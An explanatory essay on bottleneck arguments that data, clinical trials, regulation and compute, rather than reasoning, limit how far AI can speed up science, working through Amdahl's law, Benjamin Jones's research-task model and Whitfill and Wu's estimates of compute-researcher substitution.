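# Bottleneck arguments against AI's scientific impact: when data or regulation, rather than reasoning, limits progress

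## What does it mean to say that something other than reasoning limits science?

A bottleneck argument is the claim that AI will speed up science less than its abilities suggest, because progress also depends on things that reasoning does not supply. Those most often cited are measurements, trials in people, laboratory time and legal permission. "Reasoning" here means the research work that a person could do entirely through a computer, such as reading the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing code, analysing results and proving theorems.

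The argument is older than today's AI systems. In *Thinkism*, posted on his blog The Technium in September 2008, the technology writer Kevin Kelly responded to people who expected a smarter-than-human machine to cure cancer and ageing within a few years of its arrival. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that one can solve such problems just by thinking about them hard enough. Cells metabolise at their own speed, he wrote, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Recent versions of the argument concentrate on medicine. Perrigo (2026), in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials*, described clinical trials as the real bottleneck in drug development, and Fortune (2026) reported that David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, thinks AI is far from curing cancer.

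### Research as a loop

Research runs in a loop. Researchers pick a question, design a way to answer it and take a measurement. They then analyze the measurement and check whether the evidence supports the claim (validation). Using the result tends to raise the next question. A computer can complete some of these steps alone.

| Step | Can a computer complete it alone? |
|---|---|
| Question | Yes, though institutions decide which questions get money and equipment |
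| Design | Yes |
| Measurement | Only if the thing under study is itself a proof, a program or a simulation |
| Analysis | Yes, once the data exist |
| Validation | Yes for a formal proof; elsewhere it usually takes more measurements |
| Use | Seldom: somebody has to build, prescribe or authorise something |

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, asks what would limit science if machines outperformed people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer. He points out that in pure mathematics, formal methods and parts of theoretical computer science, a computer can hold the problem and the candidate answer and run the decisive check. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accordingly predicts that formal and theoretical fields will accelerate first, and that other fields will follow at a rate that depends on how well they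 clear their validation bottlenecks.

A research step can consist entirely of reading and judging and still depend on other people, so a faster reader can't finish it alone. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides a project into nine tasks and classifies only one, running the experiment, as physical. This makes biomedicine look easier to speed up with AI than it is, because the eight "cognitive" tasks include ethics approval and publication, where most of the time goes on waiting for other people. The paper cites average approval times of between 50 and 138 days, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review in each round.

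### Binding constraints, complements and substitutes

An input limits science when its shortage sets the pace, so that more of the other inputs adds little until someone relieves the shortage. Economists call such an input a binding constraint. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advises governments with the political strength for only a few reforms to look for the most binding constraint, the one whose relief would raise growth most. This may not be the constraint that looks worst. For example, removing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for growth if the country has savings to spare but too few projects worth investing in. Similarly, a step in scientific research can be slow, expensive and frustrating without being the bottleneck.

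Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the example of an air force in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Planes and pilots are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. Substitutes are inputs that can replace one another. Amodei applied the same idea to thinking. He proposed asking how much faster progress becomes when reasoning improves and everything else stays the same, and he called this the "marginal returns to intelligence".

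Whether an input can become a bottleneck depends on how complementary it is to the other inputs, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains for AI research. An input can be partly a substitute and partly a complement. A simulation that weeds out poor materials before anyone synthesises them replaces some experiments. But scientists know where to trust the simulation only because of earlier measurements, so, as DeBardeleben notes, good measurements become more valuable as simulations multiply.

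### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the bottleneck argument runs as follows.

1. Progress in a field needs some input X.
2. X is scarce, and its scarcity sets the pace.
3. Reasoning cannot replace X.
4. Reasoning cannot produce more X quickly.
5. Therefore better AI adds little to progress in that field.

One possible limit is human data, meaning measurements from people, especially from trials in which doctors give a treatment and observe its effect. A drug company must learn what its compound does in patients, and cell and animal studies predict this imperfectly, however cleverly researchers interpret them. Trials are slow and expensive, and getting more data means giving the drug to more patients and waiting for the results.

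An opponent has to reject one of the premises. They could reject the third and argue that a good enough model would predict the trial's outcome from existing data. Or they could reject the fourth, as Amodei does when he argues that intelligence can be used to get around its constraints over time.

The second premise is easier to overlook. It supports the conclusion that AI adds little only if X already limits the pace of progress today. If a field is short of both good hypotheses and laboratory time, better AI will speed it up until laboratory time becomes the constraint, and that could be a large gain. Anyone making the argument must therefore show that experiments are scarcer, relative to need, than ideas worth testing.

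DeBardeleben raises another objection to his own thesis. Choosing the best experiment and checking a conclusion are themselves partly reasoning, so capable machines should make those steps easier too. He grants this, but answers that inference still cannot supply a measurement nobody has made or the authority of an institution that is accountable for a decision.

### No effect, a capped effect, a delayed effect

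"Adds little" can mean at least three different things, and much of the quarrelling over bottlenecks comes from mixing them up.

The claim that something other than reasoning limits science can mean that AI has no effect on its pace, though hardly anyone defends this view. Amodei treats it as one of two extreme positions, the other being that superior intelligence transforms the world within days. In a footnote, he says Tyler Cowen and Matthew Yglesias have raised a similar view as a serious concern, but he doubts that either fully holds it.

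It can also mean that faster reasoning can shorten a project only by a limited amount. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that literature review and hypothesis generation take up 5 per cent of a project. Doing them a hundred times faster would then shorten the project by less than 5 per cent. The limit depends on how much of the project is reasoning, and other estimates of that share are far higher. Hebenstreit and colleagues imagine a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of laboratory work. Doing only the cognitive work a hundred times faster would cut this to about 12 months. If robots also did the compressible laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, including 3 months of biological processes that no one can speed up.

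The cap in this example is a threefold acceleration, or tenfold if AI is credited with the robots' contribution. It would be unwise to rely on the tenfold figure. Nearly all of the eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted thought the assumed speed-ups were too high for generating hypotheses and for designing and running experiments. At the upper end of the averages the paper cites, a single ethics approval would also take longer than the entire 3.6-month project.

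The third meaning is delay, where the gains are large but arrive late. The growth economist Charles Jones takes this view. He calls a task a weak link if it must still be done, improves slowly, and so holds back total output. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. He thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will accelerate economic growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

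Writers switch between these claims, sometimes within a page. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after a superhuman machine appeared, and that thinking alone could not cure cancer. He also had no doubt that such a machine would accelerate science. Those statements are compatible, but only the first two support his advice to relax. Blekhman's title denies a speed-up, but its last word, in brackets, turns the denial into a delay. If a field shows no acceleration three years after AI becomes good at its reasoning tasks, that fits all three conclusions about equally well. Later evidence could distinguish them, because under a cap the field speeds up once and then levels off, while under a delay the gains keep growing as the field overcomes one slow step after another.

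### Amodei's five limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that limit intelligence or complement it.

He begins with the speed of the outside world. Growing bacteria or other cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and long-term studies of people can take decades. Experiments often have to run one after another because each depends on what the last one showed. A big project may therefore have a minimum length that further intelligence does not reduce. One researcher in the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues had studied an effect three months after an intervention, so the study had to last at least three months.

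A lack of good data can also limit science. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology, he thinks data quality is more of a problem than quantity. The proteomics data he used to collect (measurements of large numbers of proteins at once) were noisy and did not show basic facts such as which type of cell a protein had come from.

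Intrinsic complexity limits prediction. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly.

Amodei's category of constraints from humans includes laws, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials, as well as habits and the behaviour of governments. He gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as examples of technologies that worked but lost much of their impact to regulation or misplaced fear. The last constraints he lists are physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

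These factors have different implications. Physical laws and chaos set permanent limits. A lack of data causes a delay that ends when somebody takes the measurement. Slow-growing cells fix the length of one experiment, but a laboratory with enough equipment can run hundreds of them side by side. The list perhaps gives too little weight to how quickly scientists can absorb new tools. Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted only eight researchers, but all eight rated the scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. This limit exists because scientists need time to learn what to trust, not because of a physical law or a missing measurement.

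### Evidence and rules

Data and regulation are different kinds of limit on medicine, though people often name them together. A shortage of data means there isn't yet enough evidence to know what a drug does, while a regulation is a rule that the people who made it can change.

A thought experiment shows the difference between a limit set by data and one set by regulation. If a legislature repealed every drug law, companies could sell new compounds at once, but doctors would not know which ones worked. If the laws stayed in place and someone found a complete, accurate record of a drug's effects in patients, doctors would know what the drug does, but the company would still need a licence to sell it.

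In practice, the limits set by data and by regulation are hard to separate. An OpenAI policy paper reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut its own review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after 1992, while the average length of clinical trials rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 in 2014–2018. Gathering evidence therefore takes much longer than reviewing it, but rules also affect how trials are run. The biologist Ruxandra Teslo, who has criticised Amodei's optimism about trial times, discusses osteoporosis in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a trial has to wait until enough fractures occur to support a statistical conclusion. The regulator decides whether a company must count fractures at all or may measure bone density instead.

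A limit that can be changed can still take years to change. Teslo says a late-stage osteoporosis trial takes three to five years, but the effort to qualify bone density as an acceptable measure took twelve. She also gives an example of a rule that another country could simply copy. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has received notice, whereas a US company must usually apply to the FDA first.

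### Who makes the argument

Growth economists came to this idea by studying automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones started from William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones expand. Growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Benjamin Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to research tasks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI executives' large ones to one issue, weak links.

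Drug-development researchers base their argument on past failures. Jack Scannell, who coined the name "Eroom's law" for the long decline in the productivity of drug research, is less concerned with the amount of data than with their source. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he warns that AI given results from poor biological models just produces wrong answers faster.

Some AI developers also make bottleneck arguments. Amodei predicts that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but he is "very skeptical" that it could deliver 100 years' worth in one, because experiments take time and need repeating. The OpenAI paper also places the bottleneck in the clinical pipeline. Some AI researchers apply the argument to their own work. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026),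 five participants named data as a limiting factor, and one of them said that data set the upper limit on self-improvement.

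## How much can unlimited reasoning speed up research if the other steps stay slow?

If machines became infinitely good at the research tasks they do today, and people kept doing the rest, research would go a little over twice as fast. The economist Benjamin Jones derives this figure in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* from a simple model of how a laboratory spends its budget. The figure is an illustration, not a forecast. With other assumptions about which tasks AI can do, the same model gives a speed-up by a factor of 1.44 or 225.

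### Amdahl's law

The simplest calculation of this kind comes from computing. In the 1960s some engineers thought the way to build much faster computers was to split the work between many processors. Amdahl (1967) replied that some of the work has to happen in sequence. About 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary production runs were for managing data, which he called "housekeeping". He thought a specially designed machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the computer to five to seven times its old speed, however many processors shared the remaining work.

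Amdahl wrote no equation, but the formula that now carries his name is short. Suppose that a fraction s of the total time goes on steps that stay slow, and the remaining fraction p goes on steps that become N times faster. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If slow steps take a fifth of the time, speeding up the rest can make the whole process at most five times faster.

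Blekhman used this law to calculate his saving of less than 5 per cent. Hebenstreit and colleagues use a version measured in months, dividing the time that can be compressed by the acceleration and then adding the time that can't. In their 36-month example, three months of biological waiting make up 8 per cent of the project at the start and 83 per cent once AI and robots have shortened everything else. Doubling the speed of those other steps would then save about nine days.

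Close to the limit, a small disagreement about s becomes a large disagreement about how good AI has to be, as in a dispute about Anthropic's own research. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed with its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about a fortyfold acceleration of researchers' work, and argues that about fivefold would be enough. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) guesses about 3.5-fold, and expects overall progress to lag behind researchers' productivity because AI research needs computing power as well as labour.

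These requirements differ by a factor of eleven, but they imply much closer estimates of how much research time is taken up by researchers' work. By Amdahl's formula, that work must account for 70 per cent of the time if accelerating it 3.5-fold doubles the overall pace, and 51 per cent if doubling takes a fortyfold acceleration.

### Jones's model

Amdahl's law treats the slow steps as fixed. Jones adds a budget that the laboratory can shift between tasks, and a parameter for how strongly the slow tasks hold back the fast ones.

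He treats research as a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. A task can be as broad as collecting data or as narrow as one technique in cancer biology. The tasks serve some measurable outcome Z, which might be the productivity of a factory or how long people live with a particular heart condition. If r(j) is the amount of task j that gets done, then:

rate of progress in Z = ζ · Z^φ · [ ∫ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ below 0

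The part in square brackets, raised to the power 1/θ, is an average of the outputs of all the tasks. The bottleneck parameter θ determines the type of average, and a lower θ means stronger bottlenecks. ζ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether progress becomes easier or harder as the field advances, which matters only in the longer run.

In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. Jones calls the fraction that machines do γ, the automation share. Machines include AI as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. A task's output is the amount of labour or machinery devoted to it, multiplied by the productivity of that labour or machinery. A laboratory uses a machine only if it gets more work per dollar from the machine than from a person. Jones summarises the machines' productivity in one index, M, an average that gives extra weight to the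 less productive machines.

The laboratory has a fixed budget and cannot influence wages or the price of machines. It divides the money to make progress as fast as possible. When its machines improve, it spends a smaller share of the budget on them, because it can get plenty of the machine tasks done for less money and make faster progress by spending more on the tasks that lag behind.

How much better machines speed up research depends mostly on the share of spending that goes on them. For a small improvement, the speed-up is the improvement multiplied by that share, so if a third of the budget goes on machines, making them 1 per cent more productive speeds up progress by a third of 1 per cent. Jones uses one third in his examples because official statistics put labour at about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. He points out that this is a generous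 estimate for AI, because much of the remaining third pays for buildings and materials.

### Which average?

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) explains that a rocket without an engine will not fly, however good its other parts are. Its performance is therefore not an arithmetic average of its parts, in which a very high number can make up for a low one. Exams do work like an average, since a student who gets 98 per cent of the questions right gets 98 per cent of the marks.

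Other averages are closer to the rocket example. The geometric average of two numbers is the square root of their product. The harmonic average is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The minimum is the extreme case, where only the lowest number counts. All of these are special cases of Jones's formula.

| Average | θ | Of 1 and 100 | Of 1 and infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 50.5 | Infinite |
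| Geometric | 0 | 10 | Infinite |
| Harmonic | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

The harmonic average is the natural one for speeds. A driver who covers half of a route at 50 kilometres an hour and the other half instantly has averaged 100 kilometres an hour, since the slow half still took as long as before. Amdahl's law is the same calculation, which is why Jones identifies it with θ = −1. He also uses −1 in most of his worked examples, because it is about the value that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated for the median scientific field. (Economists often describe the same thing by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. A θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of one half.)

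Jones summed this up in his talk as "Bottlenecks kill infinities." This holds for any θ below zero. At θ = 0 or above, an infinitely productive task would make research as a whole infinitely productive, as long as no other task was at zero.

### From 1.44 to 225

Suppose θ is −1 and machines take a third of the budget. If the machines become infinitely good at their present tasks, the rate of progress rises by a factor of (1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25.

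Most of that gain comes from the early improvements. By the same formula, machines ten times better than today's give a speed-up of about 1.7, and machines a hundred times better give about 2.0. Going from a hundredfold improvement to perfection adds only the last quarter.

Even a speed-up of 2.25 is too high for AI alone, because reaching it would also require telescopes and centrifuges to improve without limit. Jones therefore considers a second case, in which AI covers only half of the machine tasks. The infinitely productive share of the budget then falls from a third to a sixth, and the speed-up is (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

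So far people have kept all of their own tasks. Suppose now that infinitely good machines also take some of these over, leaving people with a fraction ρ of what they do today. The formula becomes:

speed-up = (2/3 × ρ)^(−2)

The speed-up is at most fourfold if machines take over a quarter of the human tasks (ρ = 0.75), and at most 225-fold if they take over 90 per cent (ρ = 0.1).

Jones uses a tenfold speed-up to define "transformative" AI, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by roughly ten to twenty times. Setting the formula equal to 10 gives 2/3 × ρ = 1/√10, or about 0.316, so ρ is about 0.47. Machines must therefore take over about 53 per cent of the tasks that people now do, which Jones rounds to half. If they take over less than that, the speed-up will be less than tenfold, however intelligent the machines are.

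Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Under Jones's assumptions, such AI would speed up research less than tenfold in any field where more than half of the human work can't be done on a computer. It might still double or quadruple the pace, which would be extraordinary by historical standards.

### Breadth and brilliance

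Jones concludes that how many research tasks AI can take over matters more than how well it does a few of them. The table shows how the two combine, assuming machines start with half of all tasks and a third of the spending. Jones gives the entries 2.25, 4 and 225 in the last column and the 2.25 in the bottom row, and the others follow from his formula.

| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Machines as good as now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
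|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

If a field already has machines ten times better than today's, perfecting them raises the speed-up only from 1.7 to 2.25. Having the same machines take on half of the work people still do raises it to 4.1. Tasks that are already fast add almost nothing to the total delay, so speeding them up further saves little time. Much of the delay comes from tasks that people still do slowly.

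But automating every task would raise the pace of research to only 2.25 times its present level if the machines got no better. In this example, machines do half of the tasks for a third of the money, which implies that they are about four times as cost-effective as people. If they were only as cost-effective as people, giving them every task would not speed up research.

Machines already far outperform scientists at some narrow tasks. Jones points out that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Yet he sees no comparable jump in economists' understanding of the economy. This example is suggestive but not decisive because, as Jones admitted in the talk, the rate of progress in economics is hard to measure.

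All human tasks cost the same in Jones's model, so the percentages in the first column are shares of what laboratories spend on people. An AI system that can do nine of the ten items on a list has not reached 90 per cent if the tenth, running the experiment, takes most of the payroll. By contrast, a field in which people spend nearly all their time on analysis may pass 50 per cent quickly. Jones therefore expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software design than in drug development or particle physics.

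*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the work that remains for a person who delegates a task to an AI agent. The person must specify what they want wherever the agent can't guess it, then check the output and correct mistakes. The paper assumes that a constant fraction of the decisions in a task are new to the agent, and this fraction corresponds to the slow steps in Amdahl's law. In simulations where 30 per cent of decisions are new, a better agent cuts human effort per unit of work from 0.84 to 0.36, but a task twice as large still takes about twice as much human effort.

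Liang's simulations show what follows from his assumptions, but he doesn't test those assumptions against real projects. He says the result would no longer hold if software could check the answer, as with a proof or a program that comes with tests, because most of the checking would disappear. It would also change if an agent learned what its user wanted during a task, because it would need less and less instruction. Without such improvements, small error rates matter a great deal. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred-step task without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time, so somebody has to keep checking its work. That person's time belongs with the human tasks in Jones's model, even if the task is classed as automated.

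### When money cannot relieve the bottleneck

Jones's 2.25 combines two gains. He doesn't separate them, but his equations make it possible, and the split matters for medicine.

If θ = −1 and a laboratory has divided its budget optimally, each task's share of the budget equals its share of the total delay. This follows from Jones's condition for the best budget, which is that an extra dollar must do equal good wherever the laboratory spends it. Machine tasks take a third of the money, so they account for a third of the delay.

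If the machines became infinitely good but people and money stayed allocated as before, the machine tasks would no longer cause any delay. Two thirds of the original delay would remain, so the pace would rise by a factor of 1/(2/3), or 1.5. This is Amdahl's law with s equal to two thirds.

Infinitely productive machines need hardly any money, so the laboratory can also move the third of its budget that it spent on them to the tasks that people do. Spending on those tasks rises from two thirds of the budget to all of it, so 1.5 times as much of this work gets done. Multiplying the two gains gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

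The second gain requires that money can speed up the slow step. A laboratory short of technicians can hire more, but extra money won't shorten a three-month wait to see what a treatment does or make an ethics committee decide sooner. In those cases, only the first gain of 1.5 remains.

Many real projects lie in between. Suppose machine tasks take a third of the budget and a third of the time, work that more staff would speed up takes another third of each, and a study of fixed length takes the rest. Perfect machines eliminate the first third of the time. The money saved doubles spending on staff, which halves the second third. The study takes as long as before, so half of the original time remains and the pace doubles.

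The difference grows as AI takes over more tasks. Jones's figure of 225 is 15 × 15, so if money can't speed up the remaining tasks, machines that take over 90 per cent of the human work give a speed-up of 15. The maximum of 4 also falls to 2, and for a tenfold speed-up, machines would have to take over 85 per cent of the human tasks instead of about half.

However, even when money cannot shorten a trial, it can often pay for more trials at once. If a company has ten unrelated compounds to test, running ten trials in parallel produces more results per year, even though each trial takes just as long. The second 1.5 then still applies, unless each study has to wait for the result of the last. Hebenstreit and colleagues similarly warn against confusing throughput with speed, noting that many of the most impressive figures for laboratory robots come from handling samples in parallel and running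 around the clock. For example, one chemical workflow completed 688 experiments in eight days by running 16 samples at a time.

The strength of the bottleneck affects only one of the two gains. Suppose again that the machines start with a third of the spending and become infinitely good at their present tasks:

| θ | Gain from faster tasks | Gain from moving the money | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
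| −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the pace depends entirely on the slowest task. Better machines help only by freeing up money for that task. If money can't speed it up either, even infinitely good machines make no difference. A project can be in this position even if science as a whole is not. For example, if a company has finished everything except a five-year follow-up, AI can't speed up the rest of the project.

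### Where the assumptions could fail

Amdahl's law and Jones's model both assume a fixed list of tasks. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results from Sandia National Laboratories that seemed to contradict Amdahl. Three physics and engineering programs ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one, although 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the work was sequential. Amdahl's formula would allow speed-ups of only about 110 to 200 times.

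Gustafson explained that people use a bigger computer to run a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem faster. For instance, they divide a simulated object into a finer grid. The parallel part of the work grows with the computer, while the sequential part stays about the same size and becomes negligible by comparison.

Scientists with unlimited reasoning would surely take on larger questions too. This helps if the slow step doesn't grow with the question. One telescope survey or one large set of health records can support thousands of analyses, so a field with good shared data could avoid Amdahl's limit as Gustafson's programs did. But the limit still applies to testing drugs in people, because testing a thousand candidates takes roughly a thousand times as many trials as testing one.

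New tools can also create more tasks for people. Jones cites a commentary by the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers improved key tasks enormously but people still do a high share of the important ones. Jones also expects fields that can't tolerate mistakes to add checking tasks as they use AI more. His percentages therefore apply to a set of tasks that changes over time, and a field that automates half of the work people do now could still have more than half as much human work ten years later.

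Jones holds wages and prices fixed because research is only about 3 per cent of the economy. This is reasonable for one laboratory, but more doubtful if every laboratory in a field gets the same AI at once and spends the money it saves on the same technicians and hospitals. In his San Francisco talk, Jones agreed that payments flow to whatever remains hard to do. If pay for the slow tasks rose by half, the saved money would buy no extra work, even if the work itself could be expanded, and the speed-up would fall from 2.25 to 1.5.

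He defends the assumption on the grounds that strong bottlenecks would limit how much AI disrupts the rest of the economy. That defence is fair for the smaller figures but weaker for the 225, because wages would probably change if superhuman machines did 90 per cent of researchers' work.

The results also describe only the first effect of better AI, before the field advances further. If the easiest discoveries come first, φ is below zero and each further step is harder, so the initial speed-up fades. For outcomes that grow by a percentage each year, such as income per person or the power of computer chips, the boost to the growth rate fades whenever φ is below 1, which Jones thinks is the case based on the evidence. With φ = 0 and a constant research budget, a 2.25-fold jump in the pace more than doubles the growth rate at first, but the growth rate returns to its original level by the time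 Z has risen 2.25-fold.

The slow steps could also speed up over time. Jones calculates the effect of a given level of AI, but AI will presumably keep taking over tasks, and people have good reason to speed up whichever step is slowest. Amdahl himself expected engineers to keep overcoming bottlenecks. He remarked that it is always hard to foresee how anyone will overcome the current one, because if it were easy it would no longer be a bottleneck, but he noted that engineers had got past one obstacle after another.

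Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a single θ applies to every pair of tasks. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research productivity into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, designing, and testing) and multiplies them together, so doubling any one doubles the result. A weak stage still lowers the product, as Oettl stresses, but unlimited improvement in generating ideas would bring unlimited progress even if testing never improved. That seems too optimistic for drug development, where extra ideas eventually just wait for trials.

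A single θ of −1 also has faults. Where simulations can replace experiments, the true θ may well be above zero, which would make Jones's ceiling too low. Simulation can't replace a missing licence, however, so the minimum describes that case better. Most projects contain both kinds of relationship, so one average value can describe a field tolerably well and still be badly wrong about the step that is delaying a particular drug.

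## Can the strength of a bottleneck be measured?

Economists have tried to measure the strength of bottlenecks, but nobody has yet done so well enough to predict how AI will affect a particular research field. The best evidence from science as a whole suggests that bottlenecks are strong, with a θ of about −1, but it comes from comparing people, not machines. In AI research, the same dataset supports opposite conclusions depending on what one assumes about experiments.

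The result depends heavily on the exact value of θ. With θ at −1, machines had to take over about 53 per cent of people's tasks before research could go ten times faster. The same formula gives 30 per cent with θ at −1/2 and 68 per cent with θ at −2.

### What teams of scientists show

The figure of −1 comes from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones compared teams with different members. Suppose that, based on their records, you would expect one researcher to produce work worth 1 on some scale and a colleague to produce work worth 9. If their joint papers are worth about 5, the team performs like the arithmetic average of its members. If they are worth about 1.8, the harmonic average, the weaker partner is holding back the stronger one.

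They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. According to Jones, θ appears to be below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. He acknowledges that the study varied the people and not the machines, but argues that the same principles apply.

The sign of θ probably carries over to AI. Jones suggests asking whether a mistake in one critical step would ruin the whole result. If it would, θ is zero or lower. Much research has such steps, whether people or AI do the work.

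The size is less certain. Colleagues can cover for one another, as when a good statistician redoes a weak colleague's analysis, but analysis can't replace a measurement that nobody took. Bottlenecks between tasks could therefore be stronger than bottlenecks between people. On the other hand, team members differ from one another far less than a person differs from a machine that is a million times faster. A laboratory with almost free reasoning might reorganise its work in ways that no existing team has had reason to try. −1 is therefore a sensible starting point for a typical field but weak evidence about any particular one.

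### Computing power as the scarce input

AI research needs computing power, or "compute", though it doesn't need patients or drug licences. Companies use compute to test ideas and then to train the models they release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90 per cent for experiments.

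The dispute is about what would happen if a company suddenly had millions of capable AI researchers but no additional chips. They might design better experiments, discard bad ideas sooner and learn more from small tests. Or they might produce good ideas faster than they could test them on the chips they had.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, calculated that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make AI software progress about 30 times faster if θ is −0.2. If θ is −1 and researchers and compute start with equal weight, the same formula allows only a doubling of speed. Davidson also quoted the research group Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate of θ for AI research.

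### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out to supply one. They assumed that an AI company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants done. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per researcher. A company that needs them in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. This gives an equation that they could fit to data:

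ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in the cost of researchers relative to compute goes with a 2 per cent rise in compute per researcher.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, and pay came from company accounts where these existed and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. They used the cost of renting chips as the price of compute. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

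Whitfill and Wu then considered an objection. Suppose a company has ten times as much compute as before, but its leading model also takes ten times as much to train. It can't run any more full-scale tests than it could before. If researchers need tests close to that scale, the scarce input is the number of such experiments, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. Writing T for training compute, the equation becomes:

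ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln(T) + constant

This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that companies need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions.

The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so quickly that a full-scale frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, as one would expect if it were replacing researchers. But if they spent a growing share on experiments that were getting more expensive, they presumably can't easily do without them.

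Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different samples and methods:

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

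They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the frontier version, but the 0.89 is an exception, because pricing chips differently moves the estimate below 1, where scarce compute eventually limits progress.

The frontier version has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, the constant in the equation absorbs the error, but a ratio that changed would be a problem. Because they hold the ratio fixed, the number of frontier experiments never varies in the data, and the estimate of σ depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices and training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

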